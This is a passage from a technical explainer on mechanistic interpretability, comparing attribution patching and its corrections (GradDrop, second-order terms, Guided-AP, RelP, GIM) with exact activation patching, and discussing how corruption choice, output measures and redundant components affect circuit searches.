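where the sum is over all the positions the head can attend to. Suppose, in the example, that the logit difference rises by 2 for each unit of attention moved to the word, and that everything after the weights is linear. The true effect is then −1.76. Plain attribution patching gives −0.04 and the repaired version gives −1.76.

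Keys take more work to correct because each one affects the weights at every later position, so the computation in the obvious method grows with the cube of the prompt length. But a new key changes only one score per query, and the weights on all other positions grow or shrink by a common factor. Kramár and colleagues use this to correct all queries and keys with less computation than two forward passes. On the Barcelona pair, this correction accounted for most of the improvement in ranking attention components.

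An edge that ends at a feedforward neuron can have the same problem if the neuron's activation function is flat at the starting point, and a similar repair works there. The output measure can also be flat. Some circuit searches use KL divergence to measure how far the model's output distribution has moved from the clean one. KL divergence is zero in the clean run and can't go below zero, so its slope there is zero for every component, and attribution patching gives them all a score of 0. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using measures such as the logit difference.

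### Effects that cancel

The second kind of missed component that Kramár and colleagues describe has large effects in opposite directions. A component can affect the output directly, through what it adds to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect on the logit difference is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 per cent, the estimated total is 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value, which can cause the researcher to miss the component. Understating the indirect effect by 10 per cent would give 0.19, which is too large but would not cause a miss.

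A correction called GradDrop runs the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient that flows through that layer's contribution to the residual stream. Each pass produces an estimate of a component's effect. The component's score is the sum of the absolute values of these estimates, divided by one less than the number of layers because the pass that blocks the component's own layer gives an estimate of zero.

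In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect above goes through a single later layer, blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.0. Blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The score is (1.0 + 0 + 0.1) / 11 = 0.1, ten times the plain estimate. It equals the true effect here only by coincidence. GradDrop is meant to move such components up the ranking so that researchers test them.

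The evidence for cancellation as the cause is weaker than the evidence for saturation. Kramár and colleagues took the three worst-ranked important neurons that GradDrop recovered on the Barcelona pair and divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, against a median of 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation well. The third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between two indirect paths.

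GradDrop also helps less when a study averages over many prompt pairs, because the cancellation tends to depend on the pair. Kramár and colleagues recommend using GradDrop and the query-key fix together for a single prompt pair, only the query-key fix for attention components over many pairs, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. Even with both repairs, the estimates can still miss important components, though random tests can put a statistical bound on the size of any missed effect.

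### Estimates that are too large

Saturation makes an estimate too small when the curve starts flat and too large when it starts steep and then flattens out. If the score in the sigmoid example rises from 0 to 6, the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.998, a change of about 0.5. The slope at 0 is 0.25, so the linear estimate is 1.5, which is impossible for a weight that can't exceed 1.

Syed and colleagues found errors of this sort when they tested a four-layer, attention-only model on completing docstrings, the text that documents Python functions. The model was small enough for them to patch every edge and compare the results with the estimates from edge attribution patching. The estimates agreed only weakly with the true effects, explaining 27 per cent of their variance (R² = 0.27), and the line of best fit had a slope of 0.531.

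Syed and colleagues took the edge with the largest estimate, which leads into the key of a head in the second layer, and moved its activation gradually from the clean value to the corrupted one. The logit difference rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the starting slope greatly overestimated the total change. The same happened with the other outlying edges they examined. These edges all came from the model's embeddings, the vectors that represent the input tokens and their positions. Syed and colleagues suggest that the model never receives a mixture of two embeddings in normal use. Nanda had predicted that attribution patching would do badly on embeddings, because the inputs are discrete and nothing makes the model behave smoothly between them.

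They also read the slope as showing that attribution patching estimates effects as twice as large as they are. This is right for edges chosen by their estimates: an edge with a high score has, on average, a true effect of about half that score. But it doesn't mean that the method doubles effects in general. A regression slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two spreads:

0.531 = √0.27 × (spread of true effects / spread of estimates)

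The ratio is 1.02, so the estimates are spread about as widely as the true effects. Regressing the estimates on the true effects would give a slope of about 0.51, so edges with a large true effect also tend to have estimates about half as large as they should be. The method therefore overstates the effects of the edges it selects and understates the largest true effects, as any noisy estimate would.

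### Why a poor estimate can still give a good ranking

Despite these errors, Syed and colleagues recovered known circuits better with edge attribution patching than with ACDC, an earlier automated method that removes edges one at a time and uses activation patching to test whether each removal matters. They used circuits that researchers had worked out by hand as ground truth and measured how well each method ranked circuit edges above other edges. Edge attribution patching had the highest AUC on IOI and Greater-Than.

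It is surprising that an approximation beat a search based on the real measurement. Part of the explanation is that the two results come from different tasks. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with exact patching only on the docstring task, because patching every edge of GPT-2 small would have taken too much compute. On that task, ACDC with KL divergence outperformed the gradient method. The estimates may well be more accurate on the two tasks where the gradient method did best.

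A method can also recover a circuit without estimating effect sizes accurately. On IOI, the scores of edges in the known circuit had a standard deviation of 0.1403, about 17 times the 0.0083 for all other edges. Only six edges outside the circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. With groups this far apart, an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two and still leave most edges on the right side of the cut-off. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the known circuit is also an imperfect standard, because people tracing a circuit by hand can miss edges or include unnecessary ones.

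Running ACDC on the edges that survived the gradient screen gave better results on the docstring task than the screen alone. This second step can remove edges with exaggerated scores, but it can't restore edges that the screen discarded.

Kramár and colleagues also tested how well attribution patching ranks components, by counting how many forward passes it took to find the ones with the largest true effects when searching in ranked order. It beat every alternative they tried, such as patching random subsets or blocks of components, and did only somewhat worse when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text. But they didn't test how closely the estimated effect sizes matched the true ones, so their results don't justify treating a score as an effect size.

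A ranking that is good overall can still miss many of the most important components. For attention heads, Zhang and Wang report rank correlations (Kendall's τ) between estimated and true effects of 0.35 to 0.72, depending on the model and task. They call this strong, though a τ of 0.35 means that only about 68 per cent of pairs of heads are in the right order. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, the ten heads with the highest estimates included only about half of the ten with the largest true effects.

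Their example of a missed head comes from IOI in the same model, where attribution patching found 19 of the 20 heads with the largest effects. The missing one must be head 11 in layer 4, which is part of the IOI circuit. Its effect of 0.765 is the seventh largest of all 144 heads, but its estimate is 0.174, more than four times too small, which ranks it 27th. Despite the 95 per cent overlap, someone who built a circuit from the 20 heads with the largest estimates would leave out the seventh most important head.

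### Errors that depend on the kind of component

Zhang and Wang also measured the error by component type in five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. For each type, the table gives the range of median relative errors across the models in which they tested it.

| Component | Models tested | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4 | 4–7% |
| Neurons, patched after the activation function | 2 | 4–6% |
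| Neurons, patched before the activation function | 3 | 33–35% |
| Residual stream | 2 | 42–45% |
| Output of a whole feedforward block | 1 | 46% |

The two rows for neurons describe the same intervention. Fixing the input to a neuron's activation function also fixes its output, so both patches have the same true effect. Kramár and colleagues point out that patching after the function improves the estimate only because there is one less curve to approximate. Most of the error in the estimate for the patch before the function must therefore come from the activation function. This fits poorly with Zhang and Wang's general claim that the dominant error comes from the network downstream and not from the patched component's own non-linearity. They base the claim on finding that the curvature of the activation function alone hardly correlates with the curvature of the whole path to the output.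 But by the chain rule, the activation function's curvature contributes to the path's curvature in proportion to how strongly the neuron affects the output. A comparison that leaves out this factor would show a weak correlation even if the activation function caused most of the error.

The large error for the residual stream is probably due in part to layer normalisation, which rescales the stream to a standard length before each block uses it. Suppose a stream with two entries changes from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the output measure is the first entry after rescaling. The true change in the measure is −1, but the gradient estimate is 0. At the starting point, a very small change in the first entry changes only the vector's length, which the rescaling undoes, and a very small change in the second entry has no first-order effect on the measure.

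Nanda expected patches to the residual stream near the last layer to be almost perfectly linear, but found that layer normalisation completely broke the linear approximation. He suggests treating the rescaling factor as a constant, which gives exactly −1 in this example. A mathematical analysis by Kramár and colleagues indicates that doing so helps when the two vectors have similar lengths but point in very different directions, and often makes things worse when they are close together.

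This problem affects small components much less because each is a minor part of the stream. Gradient estimates work particularly well for SAE features. Zhang and Wang found correlations of at least 0.9996 between estimated and measured effects on IOI for about 2,500 features in each of two layers of GPT-2 small.

The medians are a little too reassuring, though, because they cover all components and most have little effect. On the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the full range of effects, depending on the model and task. On factual recall, it was above 40 per cent in every model tested. The table also has no row for queries and keys, which Kramár and colleagues found were the components most often missed. Zhang and Wang patched the outputs of heads, which come after the softmax, so their low errors for attention heads don't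 cover queries and keys.

Averaging attribution patching estimates over more prompts shrinks random errors but leaves most of any error that recurs across prompts. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the method's total error in GPT-2. They also found that a component's error on one set of prompts strongly predicted its error on other prompts for the same task.

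Suppose a study screens queries, keys, values and head outputs with plain attribution patching, then confirms the top hundred by activation patching. It might find that the outputs and values of a few heads matter and that their queries and keys don't. This would imply a mechanism in which these heads attend to the same positions on both prompts and only the information they collect there differs. That conclusion could be false even if every confirmed effect is real, because saturation could have kept the important queries and keys out of the top hundred. Repeating the study with more prompts, or in another model with the same screen, could easily give the same wrong answer and make it look well replicated.

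A low estimate for a key can mean that the key has no role in the task, that it is the same on both prompts, or that the attention weight started in a flat region. The query-key fix helps distinguish these cases because it computes how far each patch moves the attention weights. If the computed weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119 when a key is patched, but the plain estimate is close to zero, researchers need to run that patch and measure its effect before reporting that the key doesn't matter.

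## Correcting gradient estimates and checking what they missed

The most direct way to check attribution patching estimates is to patch the top-ranked components and measure their actual effects, a step Kramár and colleagues call verification.

Verification catches components with exaggerated estimates, but it misses important components that rank too low to be tested. In the IOI example from GPT-2 small, patching the 20 heads with the highest estimates would expose the one that doesn't belong, but it would miss head 11 in layer 4, an important head that ranks 27th.

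Stopping tests once the measured effects get close to zero can miss important components. The rule would work well if every estimate were off by a small random amount, but saturation can give an important key an estimate near zero, which places it among thousands of components that don't matter. Patching a few hundred of its neighbours on the list and finding no effect is only weak evidence about that key.

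With 144 heads, a researcher can patch them all. With a larger pool, the researcher can either bound how much the untested components could matter or improve the estimates before ranking.

### A bound on missed effects

Kramár and colleagues get such a limit by patching many untested components at once:

1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, for instance the top 1,024.
2. Draw a random subset of the rest, including each component with a small probability p, such as 1 or 3 per cent. Patch the whole subset in one run and record the change in the output measure.
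3. Repeat this many times with new subsets. If the study covers many prompt pairs, draw a new pair each time as well.
4. For each component, subtract the average change in the runs that left it out from the average change in the runs that included it.

If effects add up, this difference is an unbiased estimate of the component's own effect. Every run provides some information about every component, so the number of runs doesn't have to grow in proportion to the number of components.

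A statistical test (Welch's t-test) then gives the largest effect that is still compatible with each component's results. Suppose there are 10,000 runs with p = 0.03, so about 300 runs include any given component, and the results have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is about 0.029. A component with an observed difference of 0.02 then has a 99 per cent upper bound of

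0.02 + 2.34 × 0.029 ≈ 0.09

The bound for the whole remainder is the highest bound of any component in it, so it loosens as the remainder grows. Among 100,000 components with no effect, the largest observed difference would be about 0.13 by chance, which gives a bound of about 0.20. Halving this bound takes four times as many runs.

In one test, on a single prompt pair, the method found the largest missed component fairly early. In a second test, over many prompt pairs with no large miss, the bound kept falling with more runs. The second test needed much less computation per prompt pair than verifying 1,024 components.

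The bound depends on the effects being roughly additive. Suppose a component has a true effect of 0.30, but patching any one of 1,000 others at the same time reduces that effect by 0.008. With p = 0.03, a typical run includes about 30 of those others, so the component's effect appears to be only 0.06. With p = 0.01, it appears to be 0.22. In general, the bias is p times the sum of the component's interactions with all the others. A smaller p reduces the bias, but fewer runs then include each component. The test also assumes that the results are roughly normal and not skewed. Kramár and colleagues found on inspection that this was mostly true. Where it may not be, they suggest a bootstrap, which takes more compute.

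The bound also covers only the average effect of patching one component alone. Two heads that each compensate when the other is patched can both have effects below the bound. So can a neuron that matters a great deal for one name in the IOI prompts and not at all for the others.

The bound's usefulness depends on the size of the effects already found. If the weakest member of a proposed circuit has an effect of 0.3 and the bound is 0.2, the search has probably not missed anything with an effect as large as that member's. If the bound is 0.5, the circuit could still lack one of its main parts.

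### Adding the second-order term

Zhang and Wang try to improve the estimates themselves. Writing δ for the change in activation, a′ − a, the Taylor terms that attribution patching drops make up its error:

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

H has one entry for every pair of numbers in the activation, but there is no need to compute it in full. Backpropagation gives the gradient, and differentiating the dot product of that gradient with δ gives the vector Hδ. This is a Hessian-vector product, and it takes one extra backward pass. The corrected estimate is

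estimate = δ · ∇f(a) + ½ δᵀHδ

In the sigmoid example, patching a key lowers its score from 6 to −2 and changes the attention weight by −0.878, while the gradient estimate is −0.020. Adding the second-order term of −0.079 brings the estimate to −0.098. This is about five times the gradient estimate but only about a ninth of the actual change, because the curve's slope and curvature are both close to zero at the starting point.

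The multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each one:

estimate = Σ [ (δ/K) · ∇f(aₖ) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀ H(aₖ) (δ/K) ]

where aₖ = a + (k/K)δ and k runs from 0 to K − 1. With eight steps, the example gives −0.894, which is within 2 per cent of the true change. Doubling the number of steps cuts the theoretical limit on the remaining error to a quarter. That limit includes a constant that has to be estimated, and with Zhang and Wang's estimates the actual error of the one-step correction exceeded it in 18 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 5 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

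They tested the correction on attention heads in fourteen combinations of model and task. The table shows the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects.

| Task | Model | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
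| IOI | Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Greater-Than | Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 |
| Greater-Than | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| Factual recall | Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Factual recall | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
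| Factual recall | Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Factual recall | Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

On IOI, five steps removed most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M. On factual recall, they removed only 6 to 23 per cent of the error, and the corrected estimates were still poor.

On IOI in Pythia-410M, applying the correction in one step more than doubled the error, which Zhang and Wang attribute to activation changes too large for a single Taylor step. The sigmoid shows how this can happen. If the score falls from 2 to −6, the weight changes by −0.878, and the plain gradient estimates −0.840. But the curve bends sharply at 2, and the correction extends that curvature across all eight units, giving −3.40. Splitting the change into eight steps gives −0.890.

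The correction also improved some rankings. In GPT-2 small on IOI, it raised the estimate for head 11 in layer 4 from 0.174 to 0.404, still below the true effect of 0.765. The head moved from 27th to 12th place, and the top 20 by corrected estimate matched the true top 20 exactly. On Greater-Than, five steps raised the overlap with the true top ten from 52 to 59 per cent, so about four of the ten most important heads were still missing.

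For neurons, an easier remedy is to patch after the activation function. The one-step correction lowered the median error for patches before the function from about a third to 12–16 per cent, but plain attribution patching after the function already has a lower error than that.

### Which estimates to distrust

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score compares its size with the size of the original estimate:

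score = |½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∇f(a)|

A score near 0 suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a score near 1 means the omitted term is about as large as the estimate. The suggested threshold for correcting a component is between 0.1 and 0.3. Head 11 in layer 4 scores 1.32, and the key whose attention score falls from 6 to −2 scores about 4, so both would be flagged for correction.

The reliability score can mislead because it depends on the curvature at the starting point. When the attention score rises from 0 to 6, the gradient estimate is three times too large. But a sigmoid has no curvature at 0, so the reliability score is 0 and the one-step correction changes nothing. When the attention score falls from 2 to −6, the gradient estimate is good, but the reliability score is 3.

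Zhang and Wang tested how well the score detects bad estimates, meaning those off by more than 50 per cent, using 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The AUC was 0.70, so a bad estimate had a 70 per cent chance of scoring higher than a good one. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 per cent of the components, including 89 per cent of those with bad estimates, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were bad. These figures imply that about 3 per cent of the unflagged estimates were bad, compared with 16 per cent overall. A low score is therefore fairly reassuring, but a component with a high score is worth patching to check whether its estimate is bad.

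They also divided the components into quarters, either by how much the patch changes the activation or by the size of the true effect, and calculated the AUC within each quarter. It was above 0.97 in the top three quarters in every model they tested, so the lower overall figure of 0.70 must come largely from the bottom quarter and from comparisons between quarters. Components in the bottom quarter barely change or barely matter, so their relative error is one very small number divided by another. Mistakes there do little harm to a search for important components. But researchers don't know the true effects in advance, so they can use only the division by change in activation to decide when to trust the score.

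### When the correction takes longer than the patch

Integrated gradients, an older way to deal with curvature, averages the gradient over several points between a and a′ and multiplies the average by δ. In the sigmoid example, averaging the slope at the midpoints of eight equal steps gives −0.882, which is slightly more accurate than the eight-step second-order correction and takes half as many backward passes. With equal compute, Zhang and Wang found no significant difference between the two methods on seven of nine tasks, and their own method did better on the other two.

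If each component moves separately while the others keep their original values, integrated gradients converges on the exact activation patching effect as the number of points grows. Its large errors on factual recall are therefore puzzling. The error was 63.9 per cent with integrated gradients and 64.4 per cent with the five-step correction in Pythia-410M, and 40.6 and 40.7 per cent in Gemma-2-2B. The two methods follow the curve differently and still agree with each other, but their estimates are far from the measured effects. On IOI in Pythia-410M, going from 10 to 35 points didn't reduce the error of integrated gradients either. Most of the remaining error is therefore probably not due to curvature. The estimates and measurements may differ in some other way, such as numerical precision or how the study averages over prompts.

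A more basic problem with correcting one component at a time is that patching the component gives the exact answer in a single forward pass. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so integrated gradients with 10 points per head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching every head takes 1,024 forward passes, which is at most a twentieth of the computation if a backward pass counts as two forward passes.

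The second-order correction can avoid this if a single Hessian-vector product is used for all components, and Zhang and Wang describe computing it that way. But changing all the components together includes their interactions in each component's correction. Suppose the output measure is f = x × y, and a patch changes both x and y from 0 to 1. Patching x alone has no effect, because y is still 0. The joint Hessian-vector product gives x a correction of 0.5, half the effect of changing both.

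These interactions can be large. In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes both of the earlier paper's authors, measured them for the 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B on IOI. The combined size of a head's interactions with the other heads was typically 77 times its own curvature. A correction taken from a joint product could therefore consist mostly of interactions. The earlier paper doesn't make clear which of its results for heads used such a correction.

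### Learning the error from a few exact patches

The October paper proposes a different approach, Guided-AP, which uses a small number of exact patches to measure errors in the gradient estimates. For a single prompt, it patches 256 neurons per layer. Of these, 64 are a random sample spread evenly over the ranking, and the other 192 are the neurons with the highest estimates outside that sample. Guided-AP then uses the median error in the random sample to correct the estimate for every unpatched neuron.

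Zhang and colleagues compared this with the alternatives in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. The error in the table is the sum of all absolute errors divided by the sum of all absolute effects, and the times are per layer. The second-order method and integrated gradients corrected only the 256 neurons with the highest estimates.

| Method | IOI error | IOI time | Factual error | Factual time |
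|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 s | 1.83% | 0.3 s |
| Verification of the top estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 s | 1.73% | 1.3 s |
| Second-order, one step | 1.32% | 18.7 s | 1.76% | 18.7 s |
| Second-order, four steps | 1.31% | 132 s | 1.76% | 132 s |
| Integrated gradients, eight points | 1.31% | 147 s | 1.76% | 147 s |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 s | 1.23% | 1.3 s |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125 s | 0 | 53 s |

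The four-step correction and eight-point integrated gradients took longer to improve the estimates for 256 neurons than exact patching took for all 14,336. Some of this gap may come from the implementation, since patches are easy to run in batches, but there is still little reason to use either method for neurons.

Guided-AP had the lowest error of the approximate methods, but a lower average error doesn't necessarily help find missed components. Adding the same number to every unpatched estimate hardly changes their order, so a neuron that ranked far too low usually stays there. Both Guided-AP and plain verification found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. The gain in accuracy depends on calculating the correction from a random sample. When Zhang and colleagues used the highest-ranked neurons instead, the correction made the estimates worse in eight of nine settings.

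For studies with many prompts, Guided-AP learns a separate correction for each component. The researchers ran 1,600 exact patches over 50 calibration prompts, added each head's average error to its estimate, and tested the result on 100 other prompts. On factual recall, the corrections reduced the error in the heads' estimated average effects by 75 to 79 per cent in two Qwen models. On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, they increased the error by 52 per cent.

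The failure is consistent with how they chose the heads to patch. On each calibration prompt, they started with the highest estimates, so they measured a head's error mainly on prompts where its estimate was high, and the error may differ on other prompts. This choice also preserves the blind spot of verification, because with 32 patches per prompt, a head that never ranks near the top is never patched and keeps its original estimate. On factual recall, the measurements covered only 13 to 18 per cent of heads. A random sample of heads would avoid both problems, but it would use most of the patches on heads that hardly matter.

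### Replacing the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses the same amount of compute as attribution patching but changes the rules of the backward pass. The new rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among the parts that contributed to it. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies its input x by a factor that depends on x, and RelP treats this factor as a constant. If a patch moves x from 1 to 0, GELU falls by 0.841. The ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 1.083, while RelP's rule gives exactly 0.841. RelP also treats the rescaling factor in layer normalisation as constant, as Nanda had suggested for attribution patching.

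On 100 IOI prompts in eight models, RelP agreed with activation patching better than plain attribution patching did, especially for large components. The largest gain was for the outputs of feedforward blocks in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching rose from 0.006 to 0.956. Correlation doesn't show whether the estimates are the right size, but it is a reasonable measure of whether they are useful for choosing targets.

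RelP also treats the attention weights as constants, which seriously limits its use for attention. Queries and keys affect the output only through those weights, so RelP gives them all a score of zero. It also ignores an earlier component's effect on where a later head attends. This matters less for the targets Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested, which were the residual stream and the outputs of attention and feedforward blocks, but RelP can't replace the query-key fix.

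### Accuracy for one component and for a circuit

All these methods aim mainly to predict what happens when a researcher patches one component, although the RelP study also tested circuits. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) instead use their method, GIM, to estimate how much a component matters when others change too.

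They give the example of a head that attends equally to two positions holding the same information. The attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values at the three positions are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two positions moves its weight to the other, and the output stays at 1. Removing both moves the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0. Activation patching the attention scores one at a time would correctly show that neither of the first two has any effect, but a circuit that left out both would fail.

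GIM deals with this by flattening the attention weights during the backward pass. The gradient for the first attention score is its weight times a sum over the other positions, where each term is that position's weight times the difference between the two values. This is zero with the real weights, but with flattened weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 it is 0.4 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.08, so the score now counts as important. GIM also holds the rescaling factor in layer normalisation constant. Where two quantities are multiplied together, it halves the gradients, because the ordinary gradient counts an input twice if it affects both.

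Edin and colleagues report that GIM achieves the best results so far on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. This benchmark builds circuits of different sizes from the highest-scoring edges, replaces the other edges' activations with values from a contrasting prompt, and measures how well each circuit performs. But when Zhang and Wang tested GIM on single heads, it did worse than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the error on the top five heads was 55 per cent with GIM, compared with 18 per cent with attribution patching. GIM's main advantage is that it deliberately gives high scores to components that have little effect when patched alone, but these scores are treated as errors when they are compared with the effects of single patches.

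The two aims don't always conflict. Zhang and Wang's multi-step correction, computed separately for each edge, also produced better circuits in five of six settings than attribution patching and a version of integrated gradients. That version of integrated gradients moves all components at once, so it needs only one set of passes for the whole model but divides joint effects among the components, as in the x × y example.

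The exception was IOI in Gemma-2-2B, where even the two circuit measures gave different rankings. One measures how much of the model's performance the circuits recover. Integrated gradients scored 3.29 on it, the multi-step correction 2.15 and attribution patching 1.28. A score above 1 means that the circuits did better on average than the full model, which is possible because they can leave out edges that hurt performance. Attribution patching did best on the other measure, which is how far the circuits' performance is from the full model's. This second measure matters more for explaining the model's actual behaviour.

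If a researcher selects components with GIM and then patches them one at a time, those that back each other up will look like false positives, and the researcher will discard the components GIM was designed to find. Checking these components requires patching them together.

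## What an exhaustive activation patching search can still get wrong

In a small model, a researcher can patch every attention head and measure each effect directly instead of estimating it with gradients. The ranking then has no estimation error, but it still depends on how the researcher corrupts the prompt, which output measure they use and which run receives the patch. A search that patches one component at a time can also miss components that matter only in combination.

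### The corrupted prompt and the output measure

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Token replacement swaps a key word for a similar one, as in the IOI and Greater-Than pairs. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the vectors that represent the words. In both cases they patched clean activations into the corrupted run, one head of GPT-2 small at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the average. The table lists the heads they detected as helping on Greater-Than; 9.1 means head 1 in layer 9.

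| Measure | Token replacement | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1, 10.4 | 0.9, 7.10, 8.10, 9.1, 10.4 |
| Probability | 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |
| KL divergence | 6.9, 7.10, 8.11, 9.1 | 5.5, 6.1, 6.9, 7.10, 7.11, 8.8, 9.1 |

Only heads 7.10 and 9.1 appear in all six lists. Head 8.11 appears in every list for token replacement and in none for noise. With noise, head 6.1 helps according to probability and KL divergence but hurts according to the logit difference.

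Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement, partly because its results on this task agree with earlier circuit studies. That agreement is weak support, since those studies also corrupted the prompt by changing the starting year to 01. Better evidence comes from IOI, where name mover heads copy a name to the end of the sentence and S-Inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated one. On clean prompts, the name movers' average attention to the right name was 0.58. With noise on the repeated name, their attention to the two names was almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered the full logit difference after token replacement (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 of it after noise. The noise therefore seems to damage more than the information about who gave the bag.

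Even with token replacement, the results depend on which words are replaced. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second mention of the giver and measured the logit difference, they detected three of the four S-Inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they instead replaced the two names in the first clause with unrelated ones, they detected all three name movers and none of the S-Inhibition heads. The first swap keeps both names in the sentence and changes which one is repeated, so it picks out heads that carry information about the repetition. The second removes "Mary" from the prompt, so restoring the S-Inhibition heads' signal about which position to attend to can't bring the name back.

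The choice of output measure can also make a component undetectable. Two heads in the IOI circuit, 10.7 and 11.10, make the right answer less likely. Swapping the repeated name left the right answer with a probability of only 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. The cut-off for harmful heads was two standard deviations below the mean effect across heads, or 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected. A stronger corruption, with three unrelated names, reduced the probability to 0.0005, and measuring probability then revealed neither harmful head. The logit difference has no such floor and revealed both heads under both corruptions.

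### Repairing a corrupted run and breaking a clean one

All these comparisons patched clean activations into a corrupted run. A search that patches corrupted activations into a clean run can give a very different list.

Suppose components a and b are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and neither feeds into the other. In an OR circuit, the logit difference is 3 if at least one of them is 1, and −3 otherwise. In an AND circuit, it is 3 only if both are 1.

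| Run | a | b | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Corrupted | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Corrupted, with a repaired | 1 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Clean, with a broken | 0 | 1 | 3 | −3 |

In the OR circuit, a and b each look important when repaired and dispensable when broken, as do any two heads that carry the same information. The AND circuit gives the opposite results because each component needs the other.

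A network may contain both kinds of circuit. Let the logit difference be

3 × (a OR b) + 3 × (c AND d) − 3

which is again 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. A search by repair gives a and b an effect of 0.5 each and gives c and d nothing. A search by breaking does the reverse. A researcher who keeps the two top-ranked components would report a and b after one search and c and d after the other, although every measurement is exact and all four components take part. Running both searches finds all four.

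Searching by repairing components in a corrupted run is closely related to searching by breaking them in a clean run. In a two-component network, repairing a alone and breaking b alone produce the same state, with a clean and b corrupted. So if repairing a restores 0.7 of the gap between the runs, breaking b must lose the remaining 0.3. A component's score when repaired depends as much on the other components as on the component itself.

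### Components that stand in for each other

In the OR circuit, both components are active on the clean prompt, and a search by repair finds them. Some networks also have backup components that do little until another component fails. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in the IOI circuit that take over some of the copying when a researcher ablates the name movers. McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation in 2023 and called it the hydra effect.

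Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference, but when a researcher ablates it, later heads make up for 70 per cent of the loss. Its measured effect is 0.3, so it ranks below a head that adds 0.4 and has no backup. The backup heads are inactive while the main head works, so ablating them one at a time shows no effect. The full loss of 1.0 appears only when the researcher ablates the main head and its backups together.

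When there are too many combinations to test, a researcher can ablate the components already found and repeat the search, so that any backups are active during the second search. This works only if the first search found the main component, which a cut-off of 0.35 would have excluded here.

Joint patching can also show the opposite of redundancy, where restoring several layers together has a larger effect than the sum of restoring each one separately. Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing to study how models recall facts. They added noise to the subject of a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", restored some clean activations, usually in several adjacent feedforward layers at once, and measured how far the probability of "Seattle" recovered. Zhang and Nanda repeated this in GPT-2 XL and compared the joint effect with the sum of the single-layer effects. At the peak,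 the joint effect was 1.40 times the sum for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten.

Searching one layer at a time showed only a weak peak in the middle of the network, so it understated what the layers do together. These layers behave more like the AND circuit, where each component needs the others, than the OR circuit, where repairing both components together has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. But a large effect from repairing five layers together doesn't show that the centre layer is important. The peak also depended on the type of corruption, and was two to five times as high with noise as with token replacement.

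### Directions trained to have a large effect

Information in a network may lie along a direction that spans many neurons, and there are infinitely many directions to try. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore trains a direction by gradient descent until patching it produces the output the researcher wants. With a for the original activation and a′ for the one from the other run, as before, patching along a direction v of length 1 gives

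a + (v · a′ − v · a) v

The intervention changes only the part of the activation along v. DAS searches far more candidates than any sweep over heads and selects among them only by their effect.

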